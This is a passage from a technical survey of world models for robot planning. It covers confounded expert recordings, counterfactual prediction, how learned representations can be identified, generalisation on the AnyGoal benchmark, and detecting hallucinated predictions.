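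The theorem also depends less on dynamics than it first appears to. In the example behind the imitator's limit, every state leads only to itself, so there are no dynamics to learn and a perfect model would not help the imitator. The planner's advantage comes from being able to score any new task, and Zhang, Huang and Du show that it would face the same limit if it had to learn each task's reward separately. In a second theorem, both learners have to learn about rewards. The planner does better there because it works out the best action for each task, while a simple copying rule can't represent the many times the best action can switch as the task changes.

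Their robot system fits the theorem's assumptions fairly well, since a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) judges the success of any task from predicted images. It also proposes moves, which the planner refines by trying variations in a video world model. For the new tasks in simulation, the researchers trained the world model on 50 exploratory attempts, without any demonstrations. On a real robot they used 10 failed attempts to put a green can in a basket. The table gives success rates in percent:

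| Test | Imitation policy (π0.5) | Same planner without the world model | With the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two familiar tasks in a row | 9.6 | 42 | 72 |
| Objects in new positions | 1.7 | 37.7 | 82 |
| New tasks in simulation | 10 | 40 | 78 |
| New tasks on a real robot | 0 | 10 | 65 |

The difference between the last two columns measures the world model's contribution. On the real robot, the model raised successes from 4 to 26 in 40 trials, a large effect from ten failures. The failures showed how the arm's movements affect a can near a basket, and the model could reuse that information for movements that succeed. The tests cover 15 tasks, far fewer than the millions in the worst-case calculation, so they support planning with a model much more directly than the theorem does.

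### Trials an agent cannot afford

An agent can't run some experiments because it can't reach the states they require. If a door stays bolted throughout practice, a robot can pull it every day and never learn how it swings. This gap does no harm while the door stays bolted, because no policy reaches the unbolted state. Once someone draws the bolt, the model has to make predictions about a state the robot could not have observed in practice.

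Other experiments can't be undone. A robot that tears off the handle gets one useful observation but can't make any more with that door. Ross and Bagnell's loop, like most theory of exploration, assumes that the learner can return to a starting state for each new attempt. Abbeel and Ng report that their first helicopter crash happened when a human pilot, deliberately exploring the limits of the controls, put so much strain on the rotor head that it broke up in mid-air. They warn that algorithms built to explore everything could blow up a chemical plant. Mainly to avoid such damage, they let the learner try only policies it expects to work.

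That rule reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a plan the model overrates can also be dangerous. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, give the example of a robot whose model loses track of an obstacle that is out of view. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and the robot may be unable to stop in time. A car would have to crash to explore the boundary of safe behaviour. *SAFER* therefore stages the failures offline and has an expert annotate them, so that the model learns about them without the car causing them.

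Safe trials are also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. If 20 pulls leave the handle intact, the rate of damage could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 pulls without damage, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Even harmless trials take time. A single robot making one attempt a minute, day and night, would need almost two years to complete the million attempts required for a table to cover ten yes-or-no facts about a door.

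## Questions that more data cannot settle

Even a robot with unlimited time to practise cannot answer every question about its doors, because some questions concern outcomes that its records do not contain. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) distinguishes three questions that someone might ask of a world model, and each needs different evidence:

| Question | Example | Evidence that answers it |
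|---|---|---|
| What usually follows in the recordings? | The expert walks up to a closed door. Will it soon be open? | More recordings of the same expert |
| What would follow if the robot imposed an action? | The robot pushes a door picked at random. Will it open? | Trials with randomly chosen actions, or recordings that contain the action and everything the expert reacted to |
| What would another action have done on one past occasion? | The robot pushed a door this morning and it opened. Would pulling have opened it? | The outcomes of both actions under identical conditions, or an assumption about how the action and those conditions combine |

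An *intervention* is an action that an agent imposes regardless of what the behaviour policy would have chosen. Researchers write its outcome distribution as P(s' | s, do(a)). An *individual counterfactual* is the outcome a different action would have had on one past occasion, with everything else about that occasion unchanged.

### The confounded door

Suppose half the doors in a building open only by pushing and half only by pulling. The right action works 90% of the time, because the doors sometimes stick, and the wrong action never works. An expert sees the hinge and always chooses correctly. A log of the expert's attempts records a closed door, the action and the outcome, but not the hinge, so it shows 90% success for both pushing and pulling. A robot that pushes a randomly chosen door will succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45.

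The hinge is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and its outcome. Write u for the type of hinge. Then

P(open | push) = Σ_u P(open | push, u) P(u | push)

P(open | do(push)) = Σ_u P(open | push, u) P(u)

The log weights each type of hinge by its share of the doors the expert pushed, which were all push-doors, whereas an intervention weights each type by its share of all the doors. The 90% is still a correct prediction for a door the expert has decided to push, because that decision shows which type of hinge it has.

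A longer log would not expose the problem. If every door in a second building opened 90% of the time with either action, an expert there who chose by tossing a coin would produce the same log. Pushing a random door works 45% of the time in the first building and 90% in the second. Yu constructs a family of two-action environments in which no learner can act optimally in all of them from recordings alone, even unlimited ones, but one informative trial can be enough to choose the best action. One push may not be enough to tell the buildings apart because doors stick, but 20 pushes on randomly chosen doors would be. The robot should expect about 9 openings in the first building and 18 in the second, and a cut-off at 14 would give the wrong answer at most about 2% of the time.

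### Repairing a confounded estimate

Randomised trials work because a coin toss decides whether the robot pushes a door, and the toss is unrelated to the hinge. The two types therefore occur among the pushed doors in the same proportions as in the building, so P(u | push) = P(u) and the observed success rate measures the effect of pushing.

Another remedy is to record what the expert saw. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that recorded outcomes reveal the average effect of every action that occurs in a given situation if the expert chooses using only information that the world model also receives, plus independent randomness. The condition fails when a ship's captain feels a current and steers against it but the log contains only camera images. Recording what the expert saw also adds no examples of actions the expert never takes. A log that included the hinge would still contain no pushes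 on pull-doors, since this expert never makes that mistake.

Recording every relevant factor can be expensive or impossible, according to *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026). In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) give the example of a doctor whose choice of treatment depends on warning signs that never reach the patient's record. The intensive-care data that Benac and colleagues used could have the same problem, because its 36 patient states leave out much of what a clinician sees.

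Venkatesh and Malikopoulos correct the expected reward using *proxies*, recorded variables that carry information about the hidden factor. The method requires certain probability matrices to be invertible, which roughly means that the proxies must vary enough with the hidden factor to distinguish its values. Their transition model still averages over the cases in which the expert chose each action, so it would predict 90% for the doors, as before.

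If nothing recorded reveals the confounder, a learner can still calculate limits on the effect. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume the worst about every occasion on which the expert did something else. For a single attempt at a door, with success worth 1 and failure 0, their lower bound for pushing is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45

The expert pushed half the doors and opened 90% of those. If pushing would have failed on all the others, as it would in the building with two types of hinge, always pushing has a success rate of 0.45. If it would have worked on all the others, the rate is 0.95, and the log is consistent with any value between the two. Using the lower bound keeps the robot from overestimating an action but can hide good actions, because an action that the expert takes 5% of the time gets a lower bound of at most 0.05 however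 well it works.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with the video game Pong. Their expert hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so a learner that cannot see the opponent overestimates the value of centre shots. They added the worst-case rule to a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action from images, and the modified version consistently outperformed the original in twelve Atari games with confounded data.

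Confounded recordings can also guide a learner's own trials. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) uses recordings of a simulated hopping robot controlled by an agent that saw all 11 state variables, while the learner cannot see the angle of the thigh joint. The method turns the recordings into an extra reward for the learner, which then tries actions itself.

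### What a different action would have done

In randomised trials in the building with two types of hinge, pushing and pulling each succeed 45% of the time. Trials would give the same rates in a building where 45% of the doors are unlocked and open either way, and the rest are locked. Suppose the robot pushes a door and it opens. Pulling that door would have failed in the first building but worked in the second. Testing more doors once each cannot show which building the robot is in.

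If the cause persists, the robot can return to the same door and pull it. It can't do this if the cause was a passing draught. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that data with one outcome per occasion cannot settle the question in general, using a simple example. Let Y(a) be the outcome of action a, and let U be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. In both of the following worlds, action a gives Y(a) = U. They differ in the alternative action a':

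- World A: Y(a') = U
- World B: Y(a') = 1 − U

Suppose U is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In World A, actions a and a' both produce U. In World B, a produces U and a' produces 1 − U. Since 1 − U is also spread evenly, each action has the same distribution of outcomes in both worlds, and even unlimited randomised trials would look identical. But if someone takes action a and observes 0.9, a' would have produced 0.9 in World A and 0.1 in World B. A learner that considers both worlds equally likely can do no better than guess the midpoint, 0.5, whatever it observed.

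A more powerful model does not settle what would have happened under a different action. Suppose a generative model produces each outcome from random noise. It could infer which noise value led to an observed outcome and reuse that value with another action. The paper proves that the noise values can be relabelled separately for each action without changing any predicted probability, and that this relabelling changes the counterfactual answers. A perfect score on the recorded data therefore does not show that reusing the noise is correct.

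### The observed outcome plus a predicted difference

An assumption from physics can supply the missing information. If the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces, then over a short time h the state changes by approximately the sum of their effects:

s' = s + h[v(s, a) + b(s, ε)] + a remainder of order h²

Here v is the action's contribution, b is the disturbance's, and ε is the disturbance that actually occurred. Writing the same equation for a' and subtracting removes b. To a first approximation, switching actions therefore changes the outcome by the same amount on every occasion, and an ordinary world model already predicts that amount. The rule is

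estimate for a' = observed outcome + (prediction for a' − prediction for a)

Suppose the model predicts that a gentle push moves a door to 40 degrees and a firm push moves it to 70. The robot pushes gently, and a draught helps the door reach 55 degrees. With a firm push in the same draught, the door would have reached about 55 + 70 − 40 = 85 degrees. The model alone would have predicted 70, the average over all draughts.

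The remainder appears because a firmer push moves the door to a different angle, where the draught acts slightly differently. If the remainder's typical size is at most Ch² for a time step h, the rule's mean squared error is at most 4C²h⁴. The disturbance usually causes variation of order h², so the unexplained share of that variation shrinks with h², and halving the time step cuts it to about a quarter. The paper also proves that no method using the same information can have a worst-case error below 4C²h⁴/(1 + C²h²), which is almost equal to the rule's bound for short steps.

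The researchers tested the rule on images from simulators of a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a reaching arm and a liquid-carrying task. For each simulator, they trained ordinary world models on 8,000 recorded episodes. Every attempt had a hidden disturbance, such as an offset in a motor's target, and the simulator could replay the attempt with another action to show what would have happened. The scores are R², the share of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that each method explained. A negative score means the method did worse than always guessing the average.

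| Method | R² on the four simulators |
|---|---|
| World model alone | 38–46% |
| Exact simulator, without the observed outcome | 49–51% |
| Copying the observed outcome | 7–44% |
| The rule, with outcomes swapped between disturbances | −15% to 6% |
| The rule | 86–96% |

The rule beat even the exact simulator because the observed outcome contains information about the disturbance that was unavailable to any earlier prediction. On a fifth simulator, an underwater vehicle, the rule needed sixteen times as much data to reach 90–94%. In another test, the rule had to find an action that would have reached a goal on the occasion just observed. It succeeded in 35–69% of cases, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the simulator but not the outcome.

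These scores depend on another network, trained on labelled images, that converts image features into physical quantities such as joint angles. The rule scored 73–94% on the four simulators when applied directly to the features. It failed on raw pixels even in a simple scene where a uniform current pushed a boat, because adding the difference between two average images to a photograph produces a blurred copy of the boat and a dark imprint instead of moving the boat.

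The rule also fails when the disturbance scales the action. Suppose a worn motor delivers 80% of its commanded force. A command of 50 newtons gives 40, a shortfall of 10, so the rule predicts that a command of 100 will give 90, but the motor will deliver 80. A shorter time step does not reduce this error relative to the effect of the wear. In the robot-hand simulator, a fault of this kind brought the rule's score down to about −12%, compared with 41–42% for the world model alone.

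Contact also causes problems because a small disturbance can determine whether a robot touches an object. For the speed of a pushed block, the rule scored between −44% and 6% even with exact average predictions, whereas ignoring the outcome scored 20–39%. A door latch would probably behave similarly, since a slightly weaker push may not release it.

Ordinary data can sometimes reveal a case where the rule fails. If outcomes vary more after strong commands than after weak ones, the disturbance probably scales the command. But similar variation doesn't show that the rule is safe. In World B, outcomes vary equally after both actions, yet the rule's mean squared error is four times that of always guessing 0.5. Being confident in the rule requires knowing how the disturbance affects the outcome, or trying both actions while the same disturbance lasts.

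All these tests took place in simulation, with actions chosen at random. If an expert had chosen the actions in response to the disturbance, the model's predicted difference between actions could itself be confounded.

### What one image leaves out

A photograph of a door standing at 45 degrees doesn't show whether it is swinging open or shut. If it moves at 30 degrees per second, it will be at either 60 or 30 degrees half a second later. When both are equally common in the data, a model trained with squared error to predict the later angle from a single image predicts 45 degrees, as if the door were standing still. More training examples of this kind only make the estimate of that average more precise.

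Two consecutive images are enough to tell whether a door is opening, because they show whether its angle has increased. LeWorldModel receives previous frames on some tasks, which can provide this kind of information. In general, an agent can infer a hidden variable from past observations and actions if the variable has affected them.

A robot that cannot see a door's hinge can learn about it by trying the door. Suppose half of all doors are push-doors, the correct action works 90% of the time, and the wrong one never works. After one failed push on a random door, the chance that it is a push-door that stuck is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If sticking is independent from one attempt to the next, a second push then works about 8% of the time and a pull about 82%. Recordings of an expert who can see the hinge show a different pattern. When the expert's push fails, the expert pushes again and succeeds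 90% of the time. A model trained on those recordings would recommend a second push, even if it had the whole history as input. The robot can use history to infer the hinge only if it knows what happens when it tries doors without seeing their hinges.

Some facts have no observable effect until it is too late to use them. A door bolted on the far side looks the same as an unbolted one until someone tries to open it. A disturbance that is newly generated at each step can't be inferred from earlier steps. *Counterfactual World Models* varied how much of the disturbance in the robot-hand simulator was generated this way. As that share rose from 25% to 100%, the world model's score fell from 72% to 38%, while the score of the rule that uses the observed outcome fell only from 91% to 86%.

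A network may also fail to use the history it has. When half of the disturbance persisted between steps, giving the world model three frames instead of one changed its score by −2.3 to +2.1 points, even though the earlier frames contained relevant information.

Hidden velocity causes less error in the counterfactual rule than in ordinary prediction. Over a short step, a door's existing speed moves it by nearly the same amount whichever action the robot takes, and the observed outcome already includes that movement.

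### Many codes for the same state

Even when observations reveal the whole state, they don't determine how a model should represent it. Suppose a model has latent state y and predictor F, and every state is recoded as T(y), where T is any invertible function. If the new predictor undoes T, applies F and then reapplies T, the two models make identical predictions about the world, so recordings alone give no reason to prefer either code. A training objective can narrow the choice, and assumptions about the world can then show how the learned code relates to the true variables.

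Three papers from 2026 prove results of this kind for models that predict the next latent state:

| Paper | Main assumptions | What the model recovers |
|---|---|---|
| *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* | Independent Gaussian variables that change in a steady, linear way | The true state, up to a rotation or reflection |
| *DSReg* | The same, and each variable affects a different set of observed quantities | Each variable separately, up to its order and sign |
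| *I Act Therefore I Am* | Invertible observations, and actions that change how each variable evolves in enough different ways | Each variable separately, up to its order and an invertible rescaling |

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study an encoder that makes successive latent states as similar as possible while keeping their distribution a standard Gaussian. As in the theorem by Zhang and colleagues on expert recordings, nonlinear distortions make the code harder to predict, so the best encoder is linear. They also prove that, within the class of worlds they consider, only Gaussian variables give this guarantee.

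Unlike the theorem by Zhang and colleagues, this one contains no actions, but both leave the same rotation undetermined.

Purposeful behaviour tends to break the Gaussian assumption. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian, a linear function recovered them with an R² of up to 0.95. On trajectories from a trained policy, the R² never exceeded 0.5. They suggest collecting data with something like a random walk, which conflicts with using an expert's recordings.

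*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) removes the rotation by examining which observations each latent coordinate affects. Suppose a door's angle affects 100 pixels of a 1,000-pixel image and the room's lighting affects all 1,000, for a total of 1,100 effects. If a rotation mixes the two variables, each coordinate generally affects every pixel, and the total rises to 2,000. DSReg therefore searches for the rotation with the fewest effects, though in practice it uses a smoother measure than this count. The method can be applied to an already trained encoder and loses no information. It can't separate two variables that affect exactly the same pixels, and the researchers have tested it only on simulated and rendered data.

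Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, use the agent's actions to separate the variables. For d variables, their theorem needs at least 2d + 1 actions that alter the variables' behaviour in sufficiently different ways. In their simulations, the average correlation between the true variables and the learned ones rose from 0.86 with five actions to 0.96 with fifty. The correlation fell to 0.53 as they removed parts of the observation, so that different states began to look the same.

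In the Gaussian model, the matrix in the theorem's condition can be invertible only if an action changes the amount of randomness as well as the average outcome. But the ideal case for the counterfactual rule is an action that leaves the randomness unchanged, because the disturbance then adds the same amount whatever the robot does. A system that is ideal for the counterfactual rule may therefore fail the invertibility condition.

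A model can retain information about variables without separating them. In one simulated environment, Liu and colleagues decoded the state from an earlier model, PLDM, with an R² of 0.989, but the average correlation between individual variables and coordinates was only 0.485.

### When the choice of code affects a plan

Rotating the learned code doesn't affect a planner that measures only the distance between a predicted state and the goal, as LeWorldModel's does, because rotations preserve distances. Klindt and colleagues prove that if rotation leaves every cost unchanged, planning in the learned code gives the same plan and value as planning in the true state.

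When a model's learned coordinates may be a rotation of the true ones, the ambiguity can matter if the goal concerns one variable. Zheng and colleagues describe a household robot that must slide a cup without moving a nearby knife. Suppose the learned coordinates are (cup + knife)/√2 and (cup − knife)/√2. A controller that changes only the first coordinate by 10 cm will move both objects by about 7 cm. To move the cup alone, it must change both coordinates by the same amount. Someone with a few images labelled with the true positions could estimate the rotation and rewrite the goal, so the ambiguity is most harmful when no labels are available.

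The rescaling that *I Act Therefore I Am* leaves undetermined keeps the cup and knife separate but can distort distances. Suppose one plan leaves the cup 3 cm from its goal and another leaves the knife 4 cm from its goal, with no other errors. If the learned code doubles the scale for the cup, the errors become 6 and 4, and a planner that minimises distance picks the second plan, which is worse. Correcting the scale requires measurements of the real positions.

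## Why predictions fail in unfamiliar situations

A robot that has seen only heavy doors with lever handles and light doors with round knobs can mispredict how a heavy door with a knob will move, for several reasons. The encoder may represent the door as light, because weight and handle type always varied together in the training data. The predictor may receive the correct state but ignore how hard the robot pushes, because the expert always pushed just hard enough for each door. Or the model may have learned that doors with knobs open at a gentle push, which was true of every door in the recordings that had a knob.

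Each kind of failure needs its own test. If a predictor still fails when it is given the true state, the encoder is not the only cause. Changing the action while holding the state fixed shows whether the predictor responds to the action. A shortcut is harder to detect because it gives correct answers wherever there is data, so the predictor has to be tested on a new combination or a new kind of question.

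Errors in the encoder and the predictor also add up. Xiong, Mu and colleagues, in *MrCoM*, bound the total variation distance between predicted and true outcomes by

ε_T + C_T × ε_S

where ε_T is the predictor's own error, ε_S is the error in the state it receives, and C_T is the fastest rate at which the outcome probabilities change with the state. In open space C_T is small, since a robot that misjudges its position by a centimetre ends up a centimetre off. At a latch it is large. If turning the handle 45 degrees releases the door, reading 44 degrees as 46 changes the prediction from shut to open.

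### Familiar parts in rare combinations

Nam and colleagues built the AnyGoal benchmark to test world models on new combinations alone. They gave four commonly used simulated tasks new goals and left the physics unchanged. A model trained on expert recordings of the original task has to predict and plan for the new goals without further training.

A new goal changes which actions an agent takes in each state. In the Push-T recordings, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. In the variant Avoid-T, the agent must reach a corner without touching the block. Each position and movement this requires is common in the recordings, but moving away from a distant block is rare.

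| Original task | New goals with free movement | New goals with contact |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom: walk through a gap between two rooms | TR-Route: follow a bent route | None |
| Push-T: push a T-shaped block into position | Avoid-T: reach a corner without touching the block | Stack-T: lay the block over the goal outline, turned the other way. Anti-goal: push the block away from the goal |
| Insert-Peg: an arm puts a peg in a slot | Avoid-Peg: move round the box without touching the peg | Extract-Peg: pull the peg out and carry it elsewhere |
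| Cube: an arm picks up a cube and places it | Cube-Hop: move and turn the gripper, leaving the cube alone | Cube-Diagonal: grip the cube by opposite edges |

Nam and colleagues checked whether each factor, such as the block's position, the block's angle or the action, was familiar on its own. At least 99% of a variant's values had to lie between the smallest and largest training values, except for angles, because they wrap around. At least 95% had to be within the distance from the training average that contains 99% of the training values, allowing for correlations. At least 95% also had to fall where the density of training data was at or above the 1st percentile of the densities at the training values. Every factor passed, in one case with 95.4% against a threshold of 95%.

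The density test was then applied to all the numbers describing the action, agent and objects together. There are 4 of these numbers in TwoRoom, 7 in Push-T, 18 in Cube and 33 in Insert-Peg. A low score means familiar values occur in combinations that are rare in the recordings.

Cube-Diagonal may not belong in the set. The gripper's angle and the cube's position are each familiar, but Nam and colleagues describe gripping the cube by its edges as a new kind of contact. As with the sliding door, whether this counts as a new combination or a new rule depends on how one divides the state into factors.

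### Planning with the true state

The study covers five models that work from images: LeWorldModel, DINO-WM, Sensorimotor World Model, DriftWorld and IRASim. Sensorimotor World Model adds an inverse model to LeWorldModel's design so that latent states must retain the effects of actions. DriftWorld and IRASim generate future images. Nam and colleagues also trained three predictors, two transformers and a small generative model, that receive the true positions and angles from the simulator and so need no encoder.

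All of them used LeWorldModel's planning method. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. The true-state columns are for the transformer with the same design as the predictors in LeWorldModel and Sensorimotor World Model. Error growth is the transformer's error over five steps divided by its error on the original task.

| Task | Error growth, true state | Planning, true state | Sensorimotor World Model | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM |
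|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 1 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| TR-Route (free) | 0.05 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 100 |
| Push-T | 1 | 93 | 85 | 85 | 74 |
| Avoid-T (free) | 1.2 | 100 | 85 | 27 | 11 |
| Stack-T (contact) | 476 | 71 | 32 | 46 | 41 |
| Anti-goal (contact) | 52 | 81 | 51 | 57 | 42 |
| Insert-Peg | 1 | 74 | 70 | 27 | 35 |
| Avoid-Peg (free) | 1.5 | 92 | 74 | 28 | 37 |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 54 | 17 | 24 | 6 | 11 |
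| Cube | 1 | 30 | 73 | 31 | 60 |
| Cube-Hop (free) | 14 | 95 | 75 | 7 | 89 |
| Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 940 | 19 | 52 | 27 | 55 |

With the true state, planning did as well or better in all four free-movement variants and worse in all four contact variants. The other two true-state predictors showed the same pattern. This is probably because free movement is nearly additive. The next position is roughly the old position plus the effect of the action, so a model can learn the two parts separately and recombine them. When a gripper touches a block, however, the effect of the action depends on exactly where they meet.

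The factor by which a model's error grows depends partly on how accurate the model was on familiar data, so a model with a small factor may have been poor from the start. On contact variants, the two transformers' errors grew by factors of 13 to 1,026. The generative predictor's error grew by a factor of at most 70, and on Cube-Diagonal it fell. But that predictor was already poor on the original Cube task, with an error of 0.052. The transformer in the table had an error of only 0.00006 on that task, which rose to about 0.053 on Cube-Diagonal.

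Planning can also succeed more often when prediction error is higher. On Cube-Hop, the error grew 14-fold while success rose from 30% to 95%. A planner needs only one action sequence that reaches the goal, and in open space many sequences reach it, so a moderately wrong model can be good enough.

On the original Cube task, Sensorimotor World Model beat the predictor that had the true state by 73% to 30%. The planner minimises the distance to the goal over all 15 state variables, including the gripper's speed and opening, but success depends only on the hand's position and angle and the cube's position. This mismatch may explain part of the gap. Nam and colleagues conclude that a predictor can have the right information in a form that doesn't suit the planner.

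### What the encoder adds to the problem

Avoid-T separates the two sources of failure most clearly. The true-state predictor succeeded every time, so the dynamics are learnable from the recordings, but LeWorldModel fell from 85% to 27% and DINO-WM from 74% to 11%. Recombining familiar positions produces images unlike any in the recordings, and an encoder that works on the training images may fail on these. DINO-WM uses a fixed encoder trained on a huge general collection of images, so broad visual training did not prevent the drop.

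Sensorimotor World Model's success rate stayed at 85%. It differs from LeWorldModel mainly in its inverse model, so this result suggests that forcing the latent state to retain the effects of actions helps in free movement. This was not enough for tasks involving contact, as success on Stack-T fell to 32%.

In TwoRoom, planning can fail on a new route even when every image is familiar. Only the agent's position changes, and the route passes only through familiar positions. Over 25 steps, all five image-based models predicted the new route more accurately than the original task, but planning got worse for three of them. DriftWorld's success rate fell from 90% to 73% even though its prediction error fell by 99%. LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 89% to 81%, and IRASim's from 76% to 62%. The true-state predictors kept a 100% success rate.

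Nam and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the learned representation, which may distort the distance between two positions. This could happen in DriftWorld, whose planner compares images pixel by pixel. If the agent is a small dot, any two images whose dots don't overlap differ by the same amount, however far apart the dots are, so the planner cannot distinguish near positions from far ones.

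The benchmark also tests whether the predictor uses the action. At each training state, Nam and colleagues replaced the recorded action with nine others, all within the range of the recordings, and measured how much LeWorldModel's internal prediction changed on average. For two-dimensional actions, they used a grid of eight directions plus staying still. For Insert-Peg, where an action consists of five motor commands, they chose actions that moved the hand to nine evenly spaced points.

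Changing the action moved the prediction least where the expert's goal dictated the action: near the gap in TwoRoom, on the approach to the block in Push-T, while carrying the peg to the slot, and low over the table in Cube. One would expect this pattern if the model had partly learned what the expert does next, but it is not proof, because the test does not compare the model's sensitivity to the action with the real environment's. In a narrow gap, for example, the walls stop sideways movement, so the real outcome should also depend less on the action.

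### Failure as a gap in the data

AnyGoal's models learned from narrow expert data by design. Hansen and Wang (2026) instead made their data as varied as they could in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but differs from what would really happen, and argue that its main cause is poor coverage in the training data.

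The dataset holds 427 hours of video with recorded actions, from 210 simulated tasks that range from robot arms to Atari games. Expert policies acted normally, with added noise, or with some actions reversed, repeated or dropped. The researchers also included random actions, inaction and people playing with a keyboard, and often switched between behaviours within one episode so that the recordings would include recoveries from mistakes. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 tasks and held out the other 10.

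Hansen and Wang distinguish three kinds of failure. In a *perceptual* failure, the encoder and decoder misrepresent the scene before the model predicts anything. For example, when shown an unfamiliar maze, the model may put the agent and goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. In *action marginalisation*, the predictor ignores the action. In *scene divergence*, a rollout becomes physically impossible, such as when the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point.

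They measure how much a model uses actions by swapping actions at random between recordings and dividing the resulting error by the error with the correct actions. A ratio of 1 means that the actions make no difference, and they count a model with a ratio below 1.1 as ignoring actions. They count a rollout as divergent if it is no more accurate than repeating the last real image.

### Warning signals

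A planner would benefit from knowing which predictions to distrust before it acts on them. Hansen and Wang tested three signals that need no labels and no extra training. The first is how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The model produces each prediction by removing noise in several steps, and the second signal is how much its estimate of the final result changes between steps. The third is how much predictions vary when they start from different random noise. Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the usual amount of motion in the scene, because more motion raises all three.

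On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's correlation with the rollout's accuracy had an absolute value of about 0.8. The next table shows how well the signals identify failures across tasks. Each score is the probability that a failing case ranks above a sound one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Signal | Model ignores the action | Rollout diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Decode and encode again | 0.89 | 0.92 |
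| Movement between denoising steps | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Spread across random noise | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Amount of motion in the scene | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The signals clearly add information about ignored actions. For divergence, they do no better than measuring the motion in the scene, so their value there is not yet established. The last row shows that the amount of video per task hardly predicts failure, so "coverage" can't just mean more video. This fits the view that variety matters more than quantity.

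The spread of predicted outcomes reflects both chance in the environment and gaps in what the model has learned, so a warning based on it would flag even a correct prediction that a door opens on half of all pushes.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) adds a separate detector to a frozen DINO-WM. The detector is a network trained on real pairs of consecutive latent states, with noise added to the second state, to find the direction back to the original. For a predicted state, the length of the network's correction is the warning signal. On two navigation tasks, the detector scored up to 0.80 without using the action as input. It can also indicate which parts of the image are wrong. In long rollouts, the fifth of image patches with the strongest warning signal contained over 80% of the error.

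Under their definitions, such a detector can miss some errors. A predicted state may be unreachable by any action, such as an agent inside a wall, or reachable but wrong for the action taken. If a model predicts that pulling opens a push-door, the result is an ordinary open door, so a check on reachability alone will pass it. Like Tian and colleagues' round-trip check, another check that Alrasheed and colleagues derived infers the action from the predicted change, but it added little in their simulators. Because the detector learns from logged transitions, it may also reject a real outcome that is missing from the log.

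### Filling the gaps

If gaps in the data cause the failures, better use of existing data should reduce them. In Hansen and Wang's recordings, some tasks last 25 steps and others 1,000, so the 20 longest tasks supplied 26% of all frames and the 20 shortest only 0.7%. The researchers continued training with each task sampled equally often. On the 200 familiar tasks, the action-swap ratio rose by 0.29, and rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels relative to repeating the last frame. (Ten decibels correspond to a tenfold reduction in squared error.) When they rebalanced only the encoder's training and trained the predictor further on the old mixture, the ratio rose by just 0.02, so the extra training steps alone do not explain the improvement.

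The ten unseen tasks were a harder test. Before adaptation, the squared error of reconstructed images was more than 100 times larger on unseen tasks than on familiar ones, and rollouts were far worse than a still image. Training the predictor alone on new recordings barely helped, because the encoder still misread the scenes. Training both on 50 recordings per task raised image accuracy almost to the familiar level. The benefit for planning depended on who had made the recordings:

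| Source of the 50 recordings per unseen task | Rollout accuracy against a still image (decibels) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| No new recordings | −12.5 | 0.28 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.7 | 0.16 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.23 |
| Agent seeks out its own warning signal | +3.0 | 0.33 |
| Expert | +2.8 | 0.36 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.36 |
| All of these | +4.0 | 0.39 |

A random policy scores 0.12 on this scale, where 1 is the best. In the fourth row, the agent imagined candidate plans and carried out the one with the highest warning signal. It reached about 90% of the score achieved with expert or human recordings without needing either, which is the best evidence that the signal finds useful gaps.

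In two rows, recordings of inaction and of random actions made the images far more accurate but the planning worse, which coverage alone does not explain. This may be partly because the planner starts its search from the suggestions of a policy trained to copy recorded actions, and a policy that has copied inaction is a poor starting point. Each score is also based on only three attempts per task, so small differences between rows mean little.

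### Coverage or structure

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a coverage problem. Nam and colleagues argue that full coverage is unrealistic, and that a model needs a structure that lets it reuse what it has learned. A rough count supports their claim about coverage. Dividing each of Push-T's 7 numbers into ten ranges gives 10 million combinations, which is within reach of Hansen and Wang's 23 million frames. Doing the same for Insert-Peg's 33 numbers gives 10³³. Many of the 33 depend on each other, since the joint angles fix the position of the hand, but even eleven independent numbers would give 100 billion combinations.

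Neither study settles whether more varied data or a different model design is the better remedy. Hansen and Wang changed the data but not the model design. Their experiments can show that adding varied data reduces errors around that data, and Chen and colleagues' results with broader robot actions agree, but they cannot show whether a different design would need as much data. Nam and colleagues tested eight existing designs on narrow data and found that they do not reliably recombine familiar parts and do worst with contact. They did not train any model on broader data or test a model built from separate mechanisms, so their experiments cannot show whether separate mechanisms would help where the training data lacks coverage.

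Both positions imply that predictions fail where the data are thin, but they differ over how much data would be enough. Nam and colleagues propose that a model needs coverage only of the few variables each part of the prediction depends on, which takes much less data if the model knows which variables those are. One could compare the positions directly by training an ordinary model on broad data and a structured one on narrow data, then testing both on the same unseen combinations.

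### Has an accurate predictor learned the law?

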